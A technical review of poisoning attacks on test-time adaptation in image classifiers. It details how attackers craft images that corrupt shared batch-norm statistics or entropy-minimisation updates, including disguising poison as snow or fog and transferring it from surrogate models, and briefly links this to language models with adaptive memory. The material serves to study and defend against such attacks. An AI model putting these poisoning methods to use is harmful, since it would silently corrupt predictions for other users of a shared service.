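# Poisoning attacks on test-time adaptation in image classifiers, and what they imply for language models with surprise-driven memory

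## How classifiers adapt at test time and where poisoned inputs enter

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means changing a trained machine-learning model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives, to cope with data unlike its training data. Researchers have developed it mostly for image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. TTA creates a security problem because anyone who supplies some of the inputs can influence how the classifier changes, and so which labels other people's pictures get. An input submitted for this purpose is a poisoned sample, and an unmodified input from an ordinary user is a benign sample. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, and Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, each presented what they believed was the first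 attack of this kind. The same concern applies to language models with a surprise-driven memory, a part of the model that changes as the model processes text, and changes more for tokens that the memory's current contents predict badly.

### Corrupted images

A classifier trained on clean photographs makes many more mistakes when the pictures are foggy, noisy or out of focus. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard way to measure this. It applies 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in low light, and defocus blur imitates a badly focused lens. For fog, an algorithm renders a different cloud over each picture.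 Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the whole set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the 10,000 test images each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of much smaller images with 10 and 100 classes. Work on TTA usually reports results at severity 5, the harshest level, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does on all three benchmarks.

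ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, correctly labels 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures but only 39.2% of the corrupted pictures in ImageNet-C, across all severities.

These benchmarks measure average-case accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur naturally. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small change someone could choose for that particular classifier. Designers have mostly tuned and ranked TTA methods on the average-case measure, so a good score on ImageNet-C is almost no evidence of how a method handles inputs chosen to do harm.

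### Recomputing the batch statistics

The simplest form of TTA works through batch normalisation (BN), a layer type that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. A deep image network turns a picture into many channels, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly some feature is present at each position. A BN layer rescales each channel:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

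Here $x$ is a value in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned weights. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch, the group of images that the hardware processes together. After training, engineers normally freeze both at their values for the whole training set because, as Ioffe and Szegedy wrote, "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically."

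Fog or noise shifts the values inside the network, so the frozen mean and variance no longer fit them. Two groups proposed the same remedy in 2020: Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, and Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They drop the frozen numbers and compute fresh ones from whatever batch has just arrived. For a batch of $N$ images whose channels are $H$ positions high and $W$ wide,

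$$\mu = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nhw}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x_{nhw}-\mu\right)^2$$

Re-estimating the normalization statistics from test images needs no labels and no training. In experiments by Schneider and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. With fewer than about eight images, the new statistics did worse than the ones saved from training, while 16 to 32 images were enough for most of the gain. For very small batches, they recommend a weighted average that counts the training statistics as if they came from some number of extra images. When that number was 16, accuracy improved even with a single test image.

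Recomputing the statistics does not always help. Nado and colleagues found mixed results for models with extensive pre-training, and weaker results for natural changes in the data than for synthetic corruptions. Schneider and colleagues tested two networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and found that recomputing the statistics made almost no difference to the smaller one and made the larger one slightly worse.

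The method gives up the property that Ioffe and Szegedy wanted. Suppose a channel has a single number per image, and a batch contains 20 images. Nineteen are benign, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the twentieth has the value 20. The batch mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5. A benign image with a value of 2, which would have stood out clearly in that channel, is now normalised to 0.22. The image itself hasn't changed, but the rest of the network receives a different number for it. In real networks, this happens across many channels and layers.

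### Updating the weights

TENT, the method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adds a second kind of change. It recomputes the BN statistics in the way just described and then also adjusts weights, so as to make the model's predictions more confident. The measure of confidence is entropy. For a batch of $B$ images, with $p(c\mid x_i)$ the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for image $x_i$, the loss is

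$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TENT}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p(c\mid x_i)\,\log p(c\mid x_i)$$

With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has entropy 0.69 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33, so lowering the entropy loss pushes predictions toward one class. Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that lower-entropy predictions on CIFAR-100-C were more often correct. TENT changes only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ in the BN layers, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When they updated every parameter instead, the adapted model never beat the unadapted one.

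On a single image, a model can minimise entropy trivially by putting all probability on the class it already ranks highest. TENT guards against this by optimising parameters shared across a whole batch of images. It therefore relies on batches for more than computational efficiency, but the shared parameters also mean that one user's image can affect the predictions for another's.

The other main family of weight updates is self-training, in which the model predicts a label for a test image and is then trained on that prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if it were true. A hard pseudo-label is the single most probable class, and a soft one is the full list of class probabilities. Some versions use only predictions above a confidence threshold, and robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) uses a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

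Wang and colleagues compared these options at severity 5, using a 26-layer network and letting the methods that update weights adapt before making their final predictions:

| Method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Recomputed BN statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| TENT | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the recomputed statistics, which account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points that TENT gains on CIFAR-10-C. The weight updates matter more on ImageNet-C, where TENT reached 44.0% error, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. An operator who stopped recomputing the statistics for safety would lose most of the benefit, at least on the CIFAR benchmarks.

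Both kinds of weight update learn from the model's own output, so they can reinforce its mistakes. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, calls this risk error accumulation when it discusses entropy minimisation. The extreme form is collapse, which *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows in a ResNet-50 adapted by entropy minimisation on images with severe Gaussian noise. Over time the model came to assign nearly every image to one class, while the size of the gradients (the signal that sets how far the weights move) jumped and then fell almost to zero. With milder noise, at severity 3, the same procedure stayed stable. The collapse happened without an attacker, so a poisoning attack can exploit a weakness that the updates already have.

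Later methods try to make the updates safer, and four of them recur in the attack literature:

- EATA, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, skips images with high-entropy predictions and images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, and it penalises changes to weights that matter for the original task.
- SAR, the method that Niu and colleagues proposed after their collapse experiments, also skips high-entropy images, steers towards weights where a small change barely alters the entropy, and restores the original weights if the average entropy drops suspiciously low.
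- CoTTA, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), takes its pseudo-labels from a "teacher", an averaged copy of the model that labels several altered versions of each image, and at every step it returns a few randomly chosen weights to their original values.
- ROID, from *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), averages the weights of different versions of the model, gives more influence to images that add variety, and corrects the predictions for how common each class is.

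Error rates differ widely between adaptation methods. On ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the ROID paper reports 60.2% error without adaptation, 54.5% for TENT, 51.7% for SAR, 49.8% for EATA and 45.0% for ROID. CoTTA had 77.0% error, well above the rate without adaptation, with large variation between runs. These figures come from the paper that introduced ROID, so the ranking deserves some caution.

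### One batch, step by step

Suppose a cloud service runs TENT and gathers pictures from many users into batches of 64.

1. The batch enters the network. At each BN layer in turn, the network computes $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ over all 64 pictures and normalises all 64 with them.
2. The network outputs 64 predictions. They depend on the new statistics and on the scales and shifts $\gamma_{t-1}, \beta_{t-1}$ that the previous batch left behind. The service returns the labels to its users.
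3. TENT computes the entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step, $\gamma_t \leftarrow \gamma_{t-1} - \eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{TENT}}/\partial\gamma_{t-1}$, and likewise for $\beta$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. The next 64 pictures arrive. The network discards $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ and computes new ones, but it keeps $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$.

A poisoned sample can do harm at step 1 by shifting the statistics used to normalise the other images in its batch, which changes the model's predictions on them. This same-batch effect ends when the batch does. The sample can also do harm at step 3 by distorting the gradient step, which changes something the model stores. This is the lasting effect, and it harms later inputs too, including those from users who never shared a batch with the attacker.

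In TENT the two effects line up neatly with statistics and weights. Other methods mix them. An older method called test-time training updates the weights first and predicts afterwards, and Wu and colleagues describe TTA in general in that order. A bent weight update then harms the current batch as well. In the other direction, a method called DUA keeps a running average of the statistics instead of starting afresh. Cong and colleagues give its rule for the mean as

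$$\hat\mu_t = (1-a_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + a_t\,\mu_t$$

where $a_t$ is a small share that shrinks over time towards a fixed minimum. A poisoned sample that enters $\mu_t$ stays in the average and fades only as new samples dilute it. If the share were constant at 0.05, half of its contribution would still be there 13 samples later. So the test for a lasting effect is whether anything that the poisoned sample changed is still in storage when the next batch arrives. It does not matter whether the stored thing is a weight or a statistic.

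Some methods, such as TENT's episodic variant, restore the original weights after every batch. Step 4 then starts from a clean model, so the poisoning has no lasting effect. But the service has already sent out the wrong labels at step 2, and the reset doesn't change how step 1 computes its statistics. An attacker can still do the same again by getting a poisoned sample into the next batch, but has to repeat this for each batch. Resetting also discards anything useful the model learned from earlier images, which is why Niu and colleagues looked for another way to stabilise adaptation.

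The same-batch effect disappears if the model adapts to one image at a time and resets in between, because the batch then contains no other images. Wu and colleagues exclude such methods from their study for this reason, and add that they usually perform worse than methods that adapt to batches.

### How this differs from older attacks

The best-known attack on image classifiers is the adversarial example. The attacker takes an image $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for an image $x'$, within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, that makes the model's loss on $y$ as large as possible. If the attack works, the model mislabels $x'$, but its other predictions don't change because its weights and statistics stay fixed. With TTA, the attacker can cause an error without altering the victim's image. Wang and colleagues suggested in the TENT paper that adaptation might one day help counter adversarial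 attacks. It may still do so, but it also gives attackers a route that a frozen model does not.

Training-data poisoning is more similar to test-time poisoning, since both harm predictions on other people's inputs. But a training-data poisoner has to get samples into the training set before the model is trained, whereas a test-time attacker only has to use the service. Wu and colleagues conclude that this makes their attack easier to deploy. Cong and colleagues stress that a training-time poison is used in many passes over the data and can influence all the weights, while a test-time poison usually gets one update to a small part of them and competes with benign samples that counteract it. Both points seem right, which would make test-time poisons easier to introduce but individually weaker.

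### What the attacker wants and knows

Wu and colleagues distinguish three attack goals. A targeted attack aims to make the model give a particular benign image a particular wrong label. Its usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs that receive the label the attacker chose. An indiscriminate attack aims to cause as many mistakes as possible, and its measure is the benign error rate, the share of benign samples that the model misclassifies. A stealthy targeted attack aims at one image while preserving accuracy on the others, so that the operator notices nothing. Work on training-data poisoning adds the backdoor, where the model errs only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a particular pattern of pixels.

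Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the current weights of the adapting model. Wu and colleagues assume such an attacker for their Distribution Invading Attack, which works through the shared batch, and also let the attacker read the benign images in that batch, as a malicious insider might. A grey-box attacker knows less, typically only the initial model or a similar one. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that this is the realistic case, because the weights change on the provider's servers with every batch, but many providers start from a public pre-trained model. Their attacker also cannot see other users' images and must inject poisoned inputs during adaptation, alongside ordinary traffic. They rule out the common technique of estimating a model's gradients from many slightly different queries, because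 each query changes the adapting model.

Su and colleagues also object that an attacker who can see the benign images in a batch can tailor the poison to that batch's statistics. A test on those same images may then show a high success rate even if the poison has hardly changed the weights, so the rate would be a poor guide to how the attack affects later users.

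## Changing other predictions through shared batch-norm statistics

In the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) from Wu and colleagues, the attacker reads the benign images in a batch and then builds a few poisoned images to go with them, so that the statistics of the whole batch push the network towards misclassifying someone else's image. Su and colleagues object to this kind of tailoring. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same attack against newer adaptation methods, and *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which deals with models that many devices adapt together, restates DIA's equations. The success rates below are from the original experiments, so they describe the networks and default settings of 2023.

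### Ten poisoned values in one channel

Suppose a batch holds 200 images and a channel has one number per image. The 190 benign values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker's 10 values all equal 10. Then

$$\mu = \frac{190\cdot 0 + 10\cdot 10}{200} = 0.5, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{190\cdot 1 + 10\cdot 100}{200} - 0.5^2 = 5.70, \qquad \sigma \approx 2.39$$

With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, a benign value of 1.0 would normally pass through the BN layer unchanged. With the poison in the batch, it becomes (1.0 − 0.5)/2.39, or 0.21, and a benign 0.4 becomes −0.04. A BN layer usually feeds into a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the weakly present feature behind the 0.4 disappears from this channel, and later layers can't recover it from there. If the benign values follow a bell curve, half of them would normally pass the ReLU, but with the poison only those above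 0.5 do, or about 31%.

Shifting the mean changes which values the ReLU removes, and inflating the standard deviation shrinks the ones that remain. Park and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls even one value in a batch can move its mean by any amount. If $m$ of $n$ values lie a distance $L$ above the benign mean, the batch mean moves by $mL/n$, and $L$ is unbounded in the proof. With real images, $L$ is limited because pixel values have a fixed range and the network maps them to finite numbers, so in practice the size of the shift depends heavily on the attacker's share of the batch, $m/n$.

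The worked example uses crude poison that pushes one channel in one direction. To do better, the attacker needs to know how a target's normalised value responds to a small change in a poisoned value. For a target value $t$ and a poisoned value $x$ in the same channel, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right) = -\frac{1}{n\sigma}\left(1 + \frac{(t-\mu)(x-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

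Wu and colleagues print a minus sign inside the bracket, but differentiating their formula gives a plus. The 1 comes from the change in the mean and the fraction from the change in the standard deviation. These two changes reinforce each other if the target and the poison lie on the same side of the mean, but oppose each other and can cancel out if they lie on opposite sides. Whether the attacker wants the value to go up or down depends on what the later layers do with it. Working this out by hand for thousands of channels is impractical, so DIA uses an optimiser.

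### Searching for the poisoned images

Write $X_p$ for the poisoned images, $X_b$ for the benign ones and $X = X_p \cup X_b$ for the whole batch. The model has three parts: the weights $\theta_A$ that adaptation updates, the BN statistics $\theta_B$, and the remaining weights $\theta_F$, which stay fixed. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{X_p}\; L\big(f(\cdot\,;\,\theta_A^*, \theta_B', \theta_F)\big)$$

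$$\text{where}\quad \theta_B' = \{\mu(X),\, \sigma^2(X)\}, \qquad \theta_A^* = \arg\min_{\theta_A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}(X;\, \theta_A, \theta_B', \theta_F)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the attacker is from their goal, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}$ is the loss that the victim's method minimises, such as entropy. In this bilevel problem, the attacker chooses images at the outer level, and the victim adapts its model to those images at the inner level. Solving it exactly requires tracing the effect of every pixel through the victim's weight update, which is slow and can give inconsistent gradients.

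Wu and colleagues take a shortcut. Most TTA methods make only one small gradient step per batch, so they assume that the weights don't move at all and set $\theta_A^* \approx \theta_A$. The network still recomputes its BN statistics, but that happens in an ordinary forward pass and needs no inner optimisation. The problem now has a single level, and the attacker no longer needs to know which adaptation method the service uses. (For a network without BN layers the shortcut would leave nothing to attack, so there the weight step has to go back in.)

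The shortcut works about as well as the full two-level attack and takes about a tenth of the time. When Wu and colleagues compared the two, their success rates usually differed by less than one percentage point and never by more than 2.6, and the shortcut sometimes did better.

The search itself is projected gradient descent, the standard way to compute adversarial examples, except that it changes the attacker's images and leaves the victim's alone:

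1. Put the current poisoned images into the batch with the benign ones and run the batch through the network, computing each layer's statistics over all 200 images.
2. Compute $L$ from the network's predictions on the images under attack.
3. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to every pixel of the poisoned images. With the weights held fixed, the statistics are the only path by which those pixels can reach another image's prediction.
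4. Move each pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers $L$, and clip the result to the valid range.

Wu and colleagues repeated this 500 times for each batch. Swapping in another optimiser from the attack literature made almost no difference on the CIFAR benchmarks.

The attacker's goal enters only through $L$. For a targeted attack, it is the cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) between the prediction on one benign image and the wrong label that the attacker has picked. For an indiscriminate attack, it is the cross-entropy on all benign images with their correct labels, with the sign reversed so that minimising $L$ makes those predictions worse. The stealthy targeted attack adds a second term to the targeted loss:

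$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x_{\text{target}}),\, \dot y\big) + \omega\,\text{CE}\big(f(X_{\text{others}}),\, y_{\text{others}}\big)$$

Here $\dot y$ is the chosen wrong label, and $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the other benign predictions correct.

DIA requires extensive access. The attacker must know the model's current weights and see the other users' images in the batch. The indiscriminate and stealthy versions also require the correct labels for those images, which an attacker who can see the images could probably supply.

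Su and colleagues warn that attacks that rely on such strong assumptions may overstate the risk. The DIA figures are best read as estimates of what a very well-informed attacker could do. More recent work has largely dropped the second assumption, and in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) the attacker sees only their own samples.

### Attack success in the 2023 experiments

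Wu and colleagues tested DIA on batches of 200 images at corruption severity 3, milder than the usual 5. They used a 26-layer ResNet for the two CIFAR benchmarks and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. The six adaptation methods were recomputing BN statistics alone, TENT, and four kinds of pseudo-labelling: hard, soft, robust, and conjugate, which derives its labels from the form of the original training loss. Each batch was one trial, and the goal was to make the model assign a random wrong label to a randomly chosen benign image. There were 750 trials for each CIFAR benchmark and 375 for ImageNet-C.

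The table gives the attack success rate when the poisoned images could contain any valid pixel values.

| Benchmark | Poisoned images out of 200 | BN statistics only | TENT | Four pseudo-label methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2–25.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7–49.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9–86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1–32.1% |
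| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6–87.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9–69.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8–96.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled 5% of the batch could make the model give someone else's image a label of the attacker's choice in at least 92.8% of trials, whichever method the service used. On CIFAR-10-C, an attacker with the same share succeeded only about a quarter of the time and needed 40 images to reach 83% to 93%. Even a quarter is far above chance, because the adapted model misclassified only about 11% of benign CIFAR-10-C images without an attack. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, any given wrong label would come up about 1% of the time.

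It isn't clear why ImageNet-C was so much easier to attack. The ResNet-50 has 53 BN layers and the ResNet-26 has 28, and Wu and colleagues at first suspected that more BN layers make a model more vulnerable. Their comparison on CIFAR-10-C gave mixed results. When models adapted only by recomputing their BN statistics, DIA with 40 poisoned images succeeded in 93.7% of trials against a wide ResNet with 25 BN layers and in 79.1% against VGG-19, an older design with 16. With 10 poisoned images, it succeeded in 16.3% of trials against the wide ResNet and 41.7% against VGG-19. They then limited the claim to attackers with enough poisoned images, but three architectures are weak evidence even for that. Image size may also matter, since an ImageNet-C image gives the attacker about 150,000 pixel values to adjust and a CIFAR image only about 3,000.

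The attacker's share of the batch mattered more than the size of the batch, much as the formula for the mean suggests. Wu and colleagues kept the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200 images. Against recomputed statistics, the success rate on ImageNet-C was practically 100% even when the attacker had a single image in a batch of ten. On CIFAR-10-C it stayed between 55% and 61%. On CIFAR-100-C, however, it fell from 94% in batches of 200 to 75% in batches of 10.

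Attacks also succeeded more often when the images were more severely corrupted, and success varied widely between types of corruption. With five poisoned images on ImageNet-C and recomputed statistics, the success rate was 100% under defocus blur and 48% under brightness changes, which do little harm to accuracy. Each figure comes from only 25 batches. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to confidence, since a prediction is easier to change when the model is already unsure of it. Training the network on heavily altered images helped a little. One such method, DeepAugment, cut the success rate with five poisoned images from 80.8% to 67.2%, but with ten the rate was still 96.0%.

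Wu and colleagues also compared the distributions of batch means and variances with and without the attack, layer by layer in the ResNet-50. The difference was small in most of the 53 BN layers but rose sharply in the last few, especially layer 52. So the optimised poison behaves quite differently from ten large values pushed into every channel, and a check on the early layers would probably miss most of the shift. They used this finding in their countermeasures.

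#### Degrading every prediction

The indiscriminate version raised the benign error rate on all three benchmarks. With recomputed statistics alone, 40 poisoned images raised it from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 poisoned images raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%. The error rate with TENT was only slightly lower in the same ImageNet-C test, at 75.0%.

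Each poisoned image caused far more mistakes on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, 10 poisoned images raised the benign error rate by 19.2 points, which is about 36 extra mistakes among the 190 benign images, or between three and four per poisoned image. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 poisoned images caused about 28 extra mistakes among 160 benign images, or less than one per poisoned image.

The frozen ResNet-50, which kept its training statistics, misclassified about 60% of these ImageNet-C images. The adapting version misclassified 57.4% with 5 poisoned images in the batch and 67.2% with 10. This attacker therefore cancelled the whole benefit of recomputing the statistics by poisoning somewhere between 2.5% and 5% of the batch.

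#### Avoiding notice

A targeted attack with 40 poisoned images also damages other predictions in the batch, which an operator might notice. On CIFAR-10-C, the stealthy version with $\omega = 0.1$ lowered accuracy on the other benign images by about 2 points and still succeeded in more than 75% of trials. Its success rate was about 10 points lower than the original attack's for most networks, and the drop was larger for the wide ResNet.

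The poisoned images can also reveal the attack. An unconstrained attack can start from random noise and produce images that still look like noise, which a person or a simple filter could reject. Wu and colleagues tried two disguises on ImageNet-C. In the first, they started from ordinary corrupted test images and limited how far each pixel could move. With a limit of 32/255, five images did about as well as five unconstrained ones. A limit of 8/255, which makes the changes almost invisible, required more images, and 32 of them brought the success rate close to 100%.

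The second disguise hides the attack in the corruption itself. If the service is receiving pictures taken in snow, a picture with slightly odd snow won't stand out. The attacker takes clean photographs, scatters many tiny snowflakes over them and optimises the intensity and direction of the flakes instead of the individual pixels. For fog, the attacker optimises the random pattern that an algorithm turns into fog. With 20 such images in the batch, the attack succeeded in 60% to 68% of trials for snow and 72% to 84% for fog, depending on the adaptation method. The same number of unconstrained images succeeded every time across the full set of corruptions, so the disguise makes the attack considerably less reliable. These rates, too, appear to rest on 25 batches each, so the small differences between adaptation methods mean little.

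### Why success against TENT is not evidence of poisoned weights

DIA succeeded against TENT in 98.7% of trials with 10 poisoned images on ImageNet-C. Besides updating weights, TENT recomputes BN statistics for every batch, and the shortcut version of DIA works entirely through those statistics. Wu and colleagues say that these attacks "only exploited" the re-estimation of the statistics. The experiments therefore don't support the conclusion that the attack corrupted TENT's weight updates and would cause lasting damage.

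In nearly every setting in the table, the method with no weight updates was the easiest to attack, and the exceptions are ties at or near 100%. The full two-level attack, which accounts for the weight update, did no better than the shortcut that ignores it. So, at the default step size, one weight update gave the attacker almost no extra influence over the current batch.

Larger weight updates actually made the attack less successful. When Wu and colleagues increased the step size fivefold, the success of five poisoned images against TENT on ImageNet-C fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. Five update steps per batch instead of one brought it down to 58.1%. If the harm were passing through the weights, bigger updates should have increased it. The likely reason for the drop is that the attacker had designed the poison for weights that stay put, and the weights then moved before the model made its predictions.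 (In these experiments, unlike in the original TENT, the model updated before it predicted.)

Large updates are still not a good defence. The larger step size lowered accuracy on ordinary corrupted images by about 4 points, and attacks with 20 poisoned images still succeeded in at least 98% of trials. An attacker who knew about the larger steps could also include them in the search.

The results are similar for ETA, the part of EATA that skips unreliable images. With five poisoned images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against ETA, well below its rate against TENT. With 20, it succeeded 99.5% of the time, and on the CIFAR benchmarks ETA was more vulnerable than TENT in almost every comparison. ETA selects images for the gradient step after the BN layers have already averaged over all of them.

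These results don't rule out lasting damage to the weights. Wu and colleagues measured success only on targets in the same batch as the poison. For every method that updates weights, they also carried the weights over from one trial to the next, so by the 300th trial the model had adapted to 299 poisoned batches. Some lasting damage may well have built up. But each trial also used new poison aimed at a new target, so we can't tell from the success rate how much of the effect came from earlier batches. To measure a lasting effect, they would have had to stop the attack and test the model on clean batches.

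One small experiment in the same paper shows harm that must have passed through the weights. Wu and colleagues attacked test-time training, the older method that updates the weights before it predicts. It trains on each test batch with a side task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. Their network used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, so one user's image could not change the prediction for another's through shared statistics. They made the poison without optimisation, by turning some images upside down. With 40 such images in a batch of 200 from CIFAR-10-C, the error rate on the benign images rose from 14.5% to 25.4%.

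## Corrupting the weights through entropy minimisation and self-training

The upside-down images that Wu and colleagues used did harm by changing the weights, but the benign images affected were in the same batch as the poisoned ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm remains for later users. The lasting harm depends on how strongly a poisoned sample moves the stored weights and how easily later benign samples move them back.

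### Which predictions produce the largest update

TENT lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, so it is tempting to assume that an image with maximal entropy causes the largest update. In fact it causes none. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, the raw score that the softmax function turns into the probability $p_j$, and $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ for the entropy of one prediction. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial p_c/\partial z_j = p_c(\delta_{cj} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{cj}$ is 1 if $c = j$ and 0 otherwise. Therefore

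$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -\sum_c p_c(\delta_{cj} - p_j)(\log p_c + 1) = -p_j\left(\log p_j + H\right)$$

The +1 terms cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. If all $C$ classes are equally likely, then $\log p_j = -\log C$ and $H = \log C$, so the gradient is zero for every logit. This derivation holds for any classifier with a softmax output.

With two classes, only the difference $z = z_1 - z_2$ matters, and the size of the gradient is $|z|\,p(1-p)$. For a hard pseudo-label trained with cross-entropy, the size is $1 - p$, shown in the last column of the table.

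| Logit difference $z$ | Probability of leading class | Entropy | Gradient size, entropy loss | Gradient size, hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With two classes, the entropy gradient peaks when the model is fairly confident, at about 82%. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, the gradient on the leading logit peaks when that class has about 67%. The entropy at that point is 1.36, compared with a maximum of 2.30. With hard pseudo-labels, the least certain predictions do produce the largest gradients, as is usually assumed.

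The logits are only part of the calculation. The gradient for a stored parameter $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} = \sum_j \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial \theta}$$

and the second factor depends on the image's features. For a BN scale $\gamma$, it includes the normalised value that $\gamma$ multiplies. Two images with identical predictions can therefore move the weights by very different amounts, and an attacker can look for images that produce large feature values as well as a suitable level of confidence. Large features can't rescue a perfectly uniform prediction, however, since the first factor is then zero for every class.

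### How self-training reinforces a wrong label

Suppose a model sees a foggy picture of a cat and gives "dog" a probability of 60%. An update on the hard pseudo-label "dog" raises the dog logit, so the model is more confident of the same mistake next time. In a toy two-class model whose only parameter is the logit difference, ten updates on this picture with a step size of 0.5 raise the probability of "dog" from 60% to 84%. Ten updates on the entropy loss instead raise it to 76%. A real network shares its parameters across images, so these updates may also make it misclassify other foggy pictures of cats as dogs.

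Neither loss pushes a prediction back towards a class that isn't leading, so the model cannot correct the error by adapting to this image alone, however many times it does so. Any correction has to come from adapting to other images, which changes the shared parameters.

When a classifier is 98% confident in the wrong class, entropy minimisation and hard pseudo-labelling both produce only a weak update, so a single such image does little damage. But the image passes any filter that rejects uncertain predictions, and its own gradient always reinforces the mistake. If confidence is near 50%, the prediction can still move towards either class. Hard pseudo-labelling pushes it strongly towards whichever class is slightly ahead, while entropy minimisation has little effect until the lead has grown.

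If soft pseudo-labels are the model's own current probabilities and the training procedure treats them as constants, the gradient for each logit is $p_j - p_j = 0$, so the weights don't change. They change only if the labels come from another version of the model, such as CoTTA's averaged teacher, or if the gradient also flows through the labels. In the latter case, the loss is the same as TENT's.

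### Poisoning without seeing the model's answers

Cong and colleagues built their test-time poisoning attack (TePA) for an attacker who knows much less than the one in the DIA experiments. This attacker can submit images to the service, knows which adaptation method it uses, and has some data resembling the model's training data. They never see the weights, the architecture or other users' images, and they don't need the labels that the service returns. They can't choose when their images arrive relative to everyone else's.

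The attacker first trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model, and uses it to alter ordinary images so that they raise the loss the service's adaptation method tries to lower. The attacker hopes that the effect carries over to the target. In the experiments, the targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The surrogates were trained on 70,000 ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR's size, so they shared no training images with the targets.

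To make it carry over, Cong and colleagues used an existing technique called Diverse Input-FGSM (DIM). At each step the attacker

1. randomly resizes the image with a probability of one half, so that the changes don't fit the surrogate too closely,
2. computes the surrogate's gradient and adds it to a running total from earlier steps,
3. moves every pixel a small amount in the direction given by the sign of that total, and
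4. clips the change to at most 32/255 per pixel.

That limit is four times the 8/255 that kept DIA's changes almost invisible. Smaller limits did less damage against all four adaptation methods.

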